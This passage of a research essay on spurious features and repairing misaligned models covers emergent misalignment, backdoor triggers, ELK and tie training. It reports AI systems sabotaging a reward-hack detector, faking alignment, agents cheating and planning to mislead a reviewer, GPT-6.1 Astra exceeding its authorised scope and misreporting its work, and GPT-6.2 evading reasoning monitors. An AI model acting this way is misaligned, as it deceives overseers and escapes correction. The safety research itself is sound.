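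In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for something like $p$ inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the activations before and after harmful fine-tuning and found several directions that had become more active. They called the most influential one the toxic persona. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to passages such as quotations from morally dubious characters.

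Pushing the original model's activations along this direction made it give misaligned answers, and pushing a misaligned model's activations the other way improved its answers. So the direction helps cause the bad behaviour rather than just correlating with it.

Wang and colleagues report that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored aligned behaviour. A few hundred examples of good code could not have taught the model from scratch why it is wrong to enslave people, so its knowledge of ordinary morality must have survived the harmful training. The same reasoning applies to the few hundred pictures that repaired the Waterbirds classifier.

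It is harder to tell whether the repair changed the readout or the persona. The steering experiments are evidence that it changed the persona, because a single direction influenced answers on many subjects. But fine-tuning can change weights anywhere in the network, so the repair may also have changed something other than that direction.

Judging the repair by behaviour alone is also risky. Betley and colleagues trained some models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. These models gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so they would have passed a test that left it out. A repaired model can still play the villain, just as a repaired classifier still represents the background, and we can't tell from a good score on familiar questions what else might bring the villain back.

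### Repairs by automated researchers

The insecure-code models are an easy case in one respect, because the researchers created the fault themselves and knew its cause. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) examines ten faults in models as their developers released them, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false), deception, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty.

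Teams of five AI agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, searched for ways to train the faults out of small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark $b$, a test with a perfect score of 1, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

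$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

If a model starts at 0.6 and training brings it to 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to 1. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to raise the geometric mean of the results, which made it hard to do well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another. Results of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.54 but a geometric mean of 0.19. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

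The best methods improved the models on all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In Petri, an automated audit in which another AI plays out difficult situations over several turns, the repaired models did better in almost every comparison. Results from optimising for only one benchmark did not generalise, as we would expect if a single test has quirks that a model can learn in place of the intended behaviour.

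The methods are some evidence of where the improvement came from, because the rules forbade the agents to use answers from a stronger model, and 74% of the methods trained the target model partly on its own outputs. Of the methods against sycophancy, 98% had the model produce non-sycophantic answers and then trained it to give such answers by default. Of those against power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give the better of two answers and less likely to give the worse one. The methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, combined further training with editing the direction in the activations that controls refusal.

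A model can supply its own training targets only if it can already produce the right behaviour some of the time, so these results are good evidence that the models could already give the intended answers. Larger training sets did not improve the scores, and when the researchers restricted either the data or the training objective in one run, the objective mattered more. Both findings fit better with a repair that redirects existing abilities than with one that teaches new ones. But rules for choosing among a model's answers are also a form of supervision. Most of the methods also changed weights throughout the network, and the experiments don't distinguish a new readout from a new persona.

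#### What 2,400 examples cost

Chen and colleagues then tested the method in a setting closer to how a developer might use it. They had Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat less capable model, repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent could choose only the training data and had to address all ten faults together. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public data sets, and reached 65% on the Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

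The Tülu 3 training recipe used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, and Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. Both figures are far larger than 2,400, but the comparison is loose because, as Chen and colleagues stress, they treated and measured only ten faults, not alignment as a whole.

The early version of Opus had also received some supervised training on data relevant to alignment. Some of what the 2,400 examples elicited may have been learned in that earlier stage, much as the Waterbirds networks learned their bird features largely from ImageNet.

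Besides the examples, the repair used information from the audit. The agent ran the audit on one solution after another and learned more from each result about which behaviour counted as good. Without a suitable audit, a developer could not have picked the winning 2,400 examples from the other candidates. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults as a problem because the agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark. They also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that seems to have taught o3 to cheat.

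The automated researchers provided more evidence that models can know the rules and still break them. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance, and one agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents planned how to describe a forbidden method so that the reviewer would approve it, which required recognising that the method broke the rules. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts.

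### Safety training that worked only in conversation

By far the strongest evidence against easy repair comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to hack its rewards, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training.

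The model learned to hack, as the researchers expected. But it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, none of which the training had rewarded. When the researchers had it work as a coding agent on the software for their paper, in 12% of runs it tried to sabotage a tool meant to detect reward hacking. This is another case of emergent misalignment, but it came from learning to cheat on tasks rather than from training on insecure code.

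The researchers then applied a standard remedy, training the model on conversations and rewarding answers that people would approve of. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it used tools and worked on its own over many steps.

The model had therefore learned a new spurious feature from the safety training meant to repair it, namely whether the input looks like a chat. Every example in that training looked like a chat, and for those examples "behave well" and "behave well in a chat" call for the same answers. Hill and colleagues found that the success of retraining classifiers depends on the balance of the new data, and here one group, the examples that don't look like chats, was missing.

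| | Chat-like setting | Agentic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the safety training | Many | None |
| Behaviour afterwards | Aligned | Still misaligned |

Anyone who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that a modest amount of training had fixed it. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's finding that a few hundred examples reversed emergent misalignment. That repair may well have been more complete, but the tests were mostly conversational, so they can't establish how the model would behave as an agent.

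More varied safety training did work, and so did preventing the model from hacking. The third successful remedy, which MacDiarmid and colleagues call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the wider misalignment largely did not appear.

The inoculated model knew as much about hacking as the uninoculated one and hacked as much in training, so neither the knowledge nor the habit of hacking is enough to produce sabotage and deceit. The effect seems to depend on what hacking implied about the model, as it did with the insecure code written for a class. This supports a change in persona, rather than in knowledge, as the explanation.

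The failure in agentic tasks is more ambiguous, because two explanations fit the same behaviour. The model could have learned to adopt one persona in conversations and another in agentic tasks, or it could have the same persona throughout and a readout that restrains it only when the input looks like a chat. Researchers could begin to tell these apart by checking whether a persona direction like OpenAI's is active in the agentic tasks and inactive in the conversations.

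### GPT-6.1 Astra

A more recent case comes from a product that OpenAI decided not to sell. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when its task is difficult or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released that September, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

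A drop from 48% to 0% suggests that the repair was very successful, but the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. OpenAI conceded this six days after the release, in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on how it reported its work.

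The model had meanwhile become better at complex tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope with letting it push through obstacles. In many tasks the two don't conflict, because the agent is allowed to overcome the obstacles it meets. A reward for finishing would then favour persistence in general, including persistence that ignores limits. This is only a guess about GPT-6.1's training, but it would explain why the improvement and the fault appeared together.

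From the outside, the model appears to have stayed competent but used that competence in unintended ways. We can't tell from the reports whether it recognised the limits it crossed. An agent that fails to disclose an action may be hiding it or may be keeping poor track of its own work. To tell which, someone would have to ask the model about its conduct, as METR did with o3, or examine its activations.

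Digital Trends also reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and continue refining the underlying model. OpenAI therefore seems to have thought the model was worth keeping, and perhaps that further training could correct it. We can infer little from this plan about how much training the correction would take, and nothing about whether it would hold in new settings.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says this was nearly two months after the company scrapped GPT-6.1, and that OpenAI had used the time to establish stronger safeguards. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI cut off internet access for its most capable models when it resumed training them. Safeguards such as monitoring and access restrictions can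 make a model safer to use without changing its goals. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 was developed from GPT-6.1, so its release doesn't show that anyone fixed the earlier model.

According to the system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported its work. This is close to one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. If the model had identified an obstacle that it then omitted, it had the relevant information but did not use it in its report.

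GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score may mean that safety is getting worse. The scores alone can't show whether this is happening. But "this looks like a test" could be a cue for good behaviour, as "this looks like a chat" was in the Anthropic study. A model that behaved well only on that cue would pass every alignment test it recognised.

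### Changing the prompt

For many purposes, changing the prompt is a much easier way to redirect a language model than any of these methods. The same model can translate a contract under one prompt and plan a holiday under another. Rohin Shah, who was sceptical of Wentworth's plan to retarget an AI's internal search, readily agrees that near-future systems will be easy to redirect by prompting. Systems that generate many candidate answers and use a separate evaluator to choose between them are also easy to redirect, since someone can replace the evaluator. Shah points out that chatbots were already easy to redirect.

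He distinguishes the ease of redirecting today's models from the claim that they contain an explicit goal that someone could find and replace. He seriously doubts that the first AI systems powerful enough to transform the world will have such a goal, and is uncertain whether superintelligent ones will.

If changing the prompt were still enough to redirect a superintelligent system, Shah would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem. For example, systems would never have started scheming against their developers, and language models would never have caused trouble by exploiting systematic mistakes in human supervision. He considers this outcome plausible, but when he judges whether a plan such as retargeting would work, he assumes that alignment is a problem, because otherwise nobody would need the plan.

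The o3 results show that prompting can fail in models well short of superintelligence. o3 attempted the task it was given, but three plain requests to do it honestly had almost no effect on how it did so. Prompting can select among the behaviours a model has learned, but here training seems to have made o3 give more weight to the score than to the request. Shah's optimistic case requires, among other things, that models not exploit systematic mistakes in supervision. A flaw in a scoring function is such a mistake, so o3 was already doing this in a small way.

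## What it takes to tell the system which target was intended

Every repair so far relied on information about the intended target. Kirichenko and colleagues had group labels, the Craftax researcher had a new reward, and the agents that repaired Claude Opus 4.8 could run an audit repeatedly. A good representation reduces how much of this information a repair needs, but some is still necessary because the same representation can serve several targets equally well.

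### One set of pictures, two tasks

In Waterbirds, the bird is the core feature only because the designers wanted a bird classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, making the background the target and the bird the spurious feature. A network trained with a 95% correlation between the two reached an accuracy of 77.4% in its worst group on ordinary pictures and 93.1% on backgrounds alone.

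The researchers also trained networks for both tasks after removing every picture in which the bird and background don't match. The two tasks then have the same training data except for the names of the labels, since every "waterbird" picture in one task is a "water" picture in the other. Only the test reflects which target the designers intended, because in a mismatched picture the wrong answer about the bird is the right answer about the background.

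In general, suppose the intended target $f$ and a proxy $g$ give the same answer on every training example. Then for every setting of the parameters $\theta$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, f(x_i))) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, g(x_i)))$$

Training for $f$ and training for $g$ are then the same computation, and more data of the same kind doesn't distinguish them because it adds equal terms to both training objectives.

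Balanced inputs also can't identify the intended target without labels. In the earlier classifier with two features, refitting on balanced data gave weights of 0.67 for the core feature and 0 for the spurious one. If we keep the same inputs but label each one by its spurious feature, the best weights are 0 for the core feature and 1 for the spurious one. The representation is the same in both cases, and the two sets of labels differ only on the half of the examples where the features disagree, so the labels on those examples determine the readout.

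Training on ambiguous data still produces a particular network, so something other than the data must determine which target the network learns. It could be the architecture, the pretraining or the optimisation algorithm, and it may happen to favour the intended target. A developer who relies on this needs a reason to expect that the intended target will be favoured.

### Honest answers and approved answers

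The problem is harder when people can't label the examples that would show which target was intended. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described one such case, which they called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The task is to find a training strategy that gets an AI system to report what it knows, however training has shaped its internals. The knowledge is "latent" when the people asking can't observe the facts themselves.

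Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an agent that judges whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer supplies the labels, and we can suppose that every label in the training set is right. The agent could learn to report its own best guess about the code, or it could learn to predict what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues call an agent of the latter kind an evaluation simulator. If both agents are skilled enough to find subtle faults, they answer as follows:

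| Code | Engineer's judgement | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Has an obvious fault | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Has a fault too subtle for the engineer | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

Only the last row distinguishes the agents, and the engineer would label it wrongly. Waterbirds images are much easier to label correctly, since anyone can recognize a duck in a forest.

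To make this precise, let $Y$ be the fact in question, $E$ the evaluator's judgement and $o$ whatever the agent observes. The honest answer is the value of $Y$ that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world, $\mathcal{M}^A$:

$$\text{honest answer} = \arg\max_{y} \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o)$$

The evaluation simulator replaces $Y$ with $E$ and gives the evaluator's most probable judgement.

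Friedl and colleagues define goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ if the same policies are optimal for both in every training distribution. CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end is a simple example. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal in all of them.

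The main theorem concerns an evaluator who is always right in training but wrong in some other distribution. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, then it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof constructs such a simulator:

1. Let $U$ reward the true answer and $\tilde{U}$ reward agreement with the evaluator. Because the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same policies are optimal for both.
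2. Take an agent with a correct model of the world that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ in every distribution, including those outside training. In training it is also optimal for $U$, so the training strategy has no grounds for rejecting it.
3. Move this agent to a distribution where the evaluator makes a mistake. It repeats the mistake, which earns 1 under $\tilde{U}$ and 0 under $U$.

The argument works for any two goals that agree in training and differ sharply elsewhere, and Friedl and colleagues prove this general version first.

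The proof is short because most of the conclusion follows directly from the indifference condition. The paper defines a strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either of them. The theorem therefore establishes that a dishonest agent is possible, but not how likely it is. It would not apply to developers who had good evidence that their training method favours honest agents.

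The paper's abstract says the result covers feedback-based strategies that depend only on the agent's behaviour. Such strategies can't separate two agents that behave identically in training, unless something else about the training method favours one of them. A strategy that also examined the agents' activations might be able to separate them, because predicting the engineer's opinion and judging the code are different computations. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability-based feedback for future work, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

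They also prove that if evaluators make mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, then under some technical conditions every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Suppose the engineer regularly approves code with a certain kind of timing fault. An honest agent loses reward each time it reports the fault, so the optimal policy is to approve the code too. Random mistakes are less harmful, because an agent that can't predict them may still do best by answering honestly.

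These results assume that the agent is ideal and that it describes the world with the same variables as its developers. An agent with very different concepts might have no clear counterpart for $Y$, which would make even the definition of honesty hard to apply.

### Searching for truth without labels

If nobody can label the hard cases, perhaps a probe could find what a model believes by looking for a pattern that only beliefs have. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposes such a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). It puts each question to the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations for both. It then trains a probe $p$ to turn each set of activations into a probability that the answer is true. For one question, with $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", the loss is

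$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Training the probe doesn't require labels showing which answers are correct.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this loss can't pick out truth. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, by outputting $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the question has the property and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller one would always be 0, so the loss would be 0, its minimum.

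A perfect probe for letter-counting may be impossible to build from the activations, or training may never find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what unsupervised methods find in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, whether film reviews were positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, the unsupervised methods recovered the sentiment well. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Two standard methods for finding the main pattern in data sorted the reviews by the added word instead. So did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy, though the probes differed only in their random starting values.

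A less artificial distraction had the same effect. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion of the film instead of the reviewer's. Plots of the activations showed both features, but Alice's opinion was more prominent. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general outlook without giving her opinion on each item. Nearly half the CCS probes learned her opinion on the items that her outlook concerned.

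The model represented the sentiment in all these prompts, but the method for building a readout picked up something else. Even when CCS works, it also needs a little labelled data, because its loss doesn't specify which side of the probe means "true". Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that later unsupervised methods will have similar trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating, though a method that used a more distinctive property of beliefs might do better.

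### Learning from the network's mistakes

Unlike unsupervised probes, which use no labels, several methods for classifiers use the ordinary labels and try to do without only the group labels. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) introduces AFR, which uses the fact that a classifier relying on the background will make most of its mistakes where the background is misleading. AFR trains a network normally on 80% of the training set, then retrains the last layer on the other 20%, giving more weight to the examples that the network handles badly.

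If the original network gives the correct label of example $i$ a probability of $\hat{p}_i$, the weight of that example is

$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}$$

where $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for unequal class sizes and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the method favours difficult examples. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example whose correct label had a probability of 0.05 counts about 52 times as much as one at 0.95, if both are in the same class. On Waterbirds, this setting gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight. In the unweighted training set, the groups' shares run from 1% to 73%. A penalty on changes to the last layer keeps the new readout from fitting the difficult examples at the expense of the rest.

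AFR beat the best published results on Waterbirds and MultiNLI among methods that use no group labels to train the network. When only a few group labels were available, it could also do significantly better than a leading method that trains on those labels.

AFR gets the extra information mainly by assuming that the difficult examples are the ones where the proxy fails. An example can also be difficult because the picture is blurred or the label is wrong, and AFR would give those examples more weight too. AFR also depends on the ordinary labels of the few pictures where the bird and background don't match. If the training set had no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, AFR would find no mistakes caused by a misleading background.

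Developers also use group labels when they choose a method's settings. Kirichenko and colleagues note that all the methods they reviewed, including those for unknown groups, are tuned on a validation set in which the rare groups are well represented. Qiu and colleagues tuned AFR on validation data with group labels, though they found that it often helped without careful tuning. Choosing among 32 settings conveys at most five bits of information, but one bit is enough to specify whether the bird or the background is the target.

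### Several readouts and a person to choose

A method can produce one readout for each plausible target and then check which is right, instead of guessing which examples break the correlation. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains several readouts that all fit the labelled data but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled examples from the new setting. It then uses a few labels from that setting to choose which readout to keep. The paper reports much better performance than earlier methods when the training data leave the target badly underspecified.

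The two-feature classifier shows why a few labels from balanced data can be enough to tell the system which target was intended. Suppose one readout uses only the core feature, the other uses only the spurious feature, and we label an example from balanced data on which they disagree. The label supports the core readout 92% of the time, and the majority of three such labels supports it 98% of the time.

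If the example comes from the original distribution, however, the label agrees with the spurious readout about 62% of the time, because when the two readouts disagree, the blurry view of the bird is wrong more often than the background is misleading. Labelling more of these disagreements would make us more confident in the wrong readout. The method therefore also requires obtaining unlabelled examples from a setting where the correlation is weaker.

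The ACE agent, which collected more coins than the standard CoinRun agent, applies a related idea, concept extrapolation, to rewards. It used no reward information from the new levels, and both goals fit the old rewards, so any preference for the coin had to come from somewhere else, such as a person's choice or a rule the designers built into the method.

A person can choose well only if the intended target is among the candidates and they can recognise its behaviour. To choose between "coin" and "right-hand end", they only need to see one level where the coin is somewhere else. It is harder to choose between an honest agent and an evaluation simulator, because this requires an example on which the two disagree, and on such an example the evaluator's own judgement would wrongly favour the simulator.

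### Equally good answers

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers, with the better one labeled. If the better answers also tend to be longer or more flattering, the model can learn to prefer length or flattery. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in other ways. For each of these ties, the developer picks the "better" answer at random.

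Random labels may seem to teach a model nothing, so the mechanism needs explaining. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard training method, gives each pair of answers a margin $m$. The margin measures how much more the model has raised the probability of one answer than that of the other, compared with an earlier version of the model. If the label favours the first answer, the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. If it favours the other answer, the loss is $-\log \sigma(-m)$. A tie is equally likely to get either label, so its average loss is

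$$\ell_{\text{tie}}(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\right], \qquad \frac{d\ell_{\text{tie}}}{dm} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)$$

This loss is lowest at $m = 0$, where the model has no preference. Suppose the model prefers the longer of two equally good answers by a margin of 2. A label that agrees with the model raises the margin with a force of 0.12, while one that disagrees lowers it with a force of 0.88, so on average the margin shrinks. Because the answers are equally good, under the paper's assumptions training can shrink the margin only by giving less weight to features such as length.

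We can add ties to the two-feature classifier by treating $c$ and $s$ as differences between two answers and the label as a record of which is better. In a tie, $c$ is 0 and only $s$ varies. For every 100 ordinary comparisons, we add 30 ties and refit the weights by least squares:

| Ties | Weights (core, spurious) | Accuracy where features disagree | Accuracy on the training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
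| None | 0.28, 0.65 | 3% | 95% |
| Spurious difference of 1 | 0.43, 0.39 | 55% | 97% |
| Spurious difference of 2 | 0.56, 0.18 | 83% | 96% |

As we add more ties, the weights approach 0.67 and 0, the same as on balanced data. Ties alone would not be enough, because only the ordinary comparisons show whether a high value of $c$ is good or bad.

Moya and colleagues prove a more general version for log-linear policies, which apply adjustable weights to a fixed set of features. Ordinary preference training puts weight on spurious features even with unlimited data, and ties reduce that weight. In an experiment with a neural network, accuracy on data with the correlations reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the training set, accuracy rose to about 70% once the set reached 32,000 pairs.

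They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance to the convention centre, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the street number and the size of the lobby, had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's value in training. The researchers tested the model with that correlation intact, removed or reversed:

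| Training data | Intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The contrast between the two kinds of tie matches the worked example and shows that the improvement isn't just due to extra data. Oddly, the model with the better ties scored higher with the correlation reversed than with it removed. A small remaining preference for the irrelevant details would have the opposite effect, so the weights may have changed in other ways too. The hotel descriptions were synthetic and the model was small, so we don't know how well the method would work against flattery in a large chatbot.

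Tie training uses judgements that two answers are equally good. The judge doesn't need to know that the spurious feature exists, as long as the answers in some ties differ in it. This is an advantage over group labels, which require someone to have identified the background as the problem.

Ties can also reveal a model's fault before training on them corrects it. If two answers are equally good, a large margin between them means the model is responding to something irrelevant. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to choose which ties to train on. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model is already indifferent between the two answers, and under certain assumptions the ties with the largest margins are the best choice for a method that sees only the margins. In their experiments, choosing ties this way reduced reliance on spurious features about as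 much as random selection did, but with fewer ties. However, they made their candidate ties by changing known spurious features of an answer, so this version does require someone to know what to change.

A tie label is also only as reliable as the judge who assigns it. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* considered a judge who can't tell whether an answer is good, only whether it looks good after careful checking. The respondent agreed that tie training can't take a model beyond that standard. It can still stop the model from preferring answers that look good only at a glance. That is worthwhile, but the model could still learn to satisfy the careful judge, as the evaluation simulator does.

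### Naming the feature

With a language model, a developer can also say which feature matters. In August 2026, researchers measured how much this helps by giving a model data in which two features always occurred together. For example, they trained it to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. When they then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language rather than by type of text.

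They repeated this with 37 features, ranging from capital letters and emotional tone to lying and sycophancy. These gave 663 usable pairs. They tested each pair with the correlation running in both directions, for 1,326 contests in total. They used two kinds of classifier, a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-1.7B (a small open model) and probes on the original model's activations.

For each contest, they calculated how strongly the classifier favoured feature $A$ over feature $B$ in the test passages, measured in log-odds. A single strength for each feature was enough to predict most of the results:

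$$\text{preference for } A \text{ over } B \approx \text{strength}(A) - \text{strength}(B)$$

Strengths fitted to the other pairs predicted the winner in 92.4% of held-out pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. So when the data don't determine the target, the result depends predictably on which features the model and the training method favour, which may not be the ones the designers want.

The language of a passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest between lying and emotional tone, the classifier confidently labelled a passage about ocean tides by its flat tone, although every sentence in it was false.

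The researchers then named the intended feature in the prompt during training and told the model to ignore everything else. This made the fine-tuned model rely more on the named feature in the large majority of cases, including most of those where it had favoured another feature. The instruction hardly changed the probe results, even when it came before the passage and could have influenced how the model represented the passage. Naming the feature therefore seems to change how the model uses its representation much more than the representation itself.

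o3 kept cheating after plain instructions to stop, but it received them after reinforcement learning had already shaped its behaviour. The Qwen model was given the feature's name with every example as it learned the task, so the two results need not conflict. Naming a feature also relies on the model already knowing what the words refer to. It can work only if the developer has words for the target and the model understands them as intended.

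Adding examples also helped. For each pair of features, the researchers added a third type of passage in which the two features disagreed, labelled by the weaker one. The model then classified the fourth type correctly in 69% of cases. Most failures occurred when the gap in strength was very large, and they mainly involved safety-relevant features such as lying, where correct classification matters most. The number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data, unlike in the argument about reward in mazes, where the share determines how much reward an agent can lose by following a proxy.

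The researchers had an AI system carry out most of the experiments and did not review its code in detail. They think at least one of their conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong, and they give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. AI models also wrote the passages and checked their labels. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the safety-relevant features, especially harmfulness, were stronger under fine-tuning, and naming worked even for lying. These features may therefore be weak partly because of the limitations of small models.

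### Supplying such data for an agent

To provide disambiguating data for an agent, people have to foresee situations where the intended goal and the proxy might require different actions, create those situations, and correctly judge what the agent does in them.

CoinRun makes all of this easy. The designers know they want the coin, a program can move it, and the game registers when the agent touches it. To move the coin in 2% of 100,000 levels, they only have to generate 2,000 levels. They don't have to know the exact proxy, because placing the coin randomly separates it from both the end wall and the direction "right". Variety can therefore replace some foresight, as it does with ties, but someone still has to choose what to vary. For example, Anthropic's researchers safety-trained a model only on conversations, and it stayed misaligned in agentic tasks.

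Creating the situation is harder when the difference appears only once an agent has enough skill and freedom. For most of its training, an agent's best way to appear successful may be to do the work well. Once it can tamper with the evidence or evade supervision, it can appear successful without doing the work well. Developers can't safely give it a real opportunity to do serious damage, so they have to simulate one. The simulated opportunities then all share a feature that real ones lack. If the agent can detect that feature, the training data are ambiguous again, this time between "never tamper" and "never tamper in a simulation".

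Judging the work may be the most serious difficulty, because the cases that distinguish honest work from work that only looks good are often the ones that mislead the judge. Waiting sometimes helps. An engineer who misses a fault when reading a program may find it after the program crashes, and can then label the original code correctly. Developers can also plant a fault, so that they know the right answer even if an ordinary reviewer would miss it. Both methods give reliable labels for the kinds of fault that people eventually discover or think to plant. If nobody discovers a fault, the judge will label the work as good, and an agent that learns to predict such oversights will earn more reward than an honest one.

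## When the intended concept was never learned

Correct labels can repair a readout only if the representation contains the feature that the labels mark. As Hill and colleagues point out, every version of last-layer retraining relies on the original training having learned both the core feature and the spurious one. Sometimes it hasn't, and the core feature may be missing from the representation or present in a form that a new readout can't use well.

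### Digits above clothes and cars

The Dominoes data set, which Kirichenko and colleagues used to look for unused features, also shows where a new readout fails. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture, which is a digit, a small picture of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, or a small colour photograph of a vehicle from CIFAR-10. The networks trained on these images from scratch.

When the upper digit and the label always matched in training, all three networks had 0% accuracy in their worst group. A probe could still identify the lower digits and the clothes with high accuracy, but not the cars and trucks. The picture changes again when we compare each probe with the control, a network that had trained only on the upper digits:

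| Lower half | Control | Network trained with a perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same as the control |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same as the control |

Guessing would give 50%. The coats and dresses are decodable, but there is no sign that the network learned anything from them, because features for telling a 0 from a 1 distinguish them just as well. Those features are nearly useless for telling cars from trucks, and training with a perfect correlation did not noticeably help.

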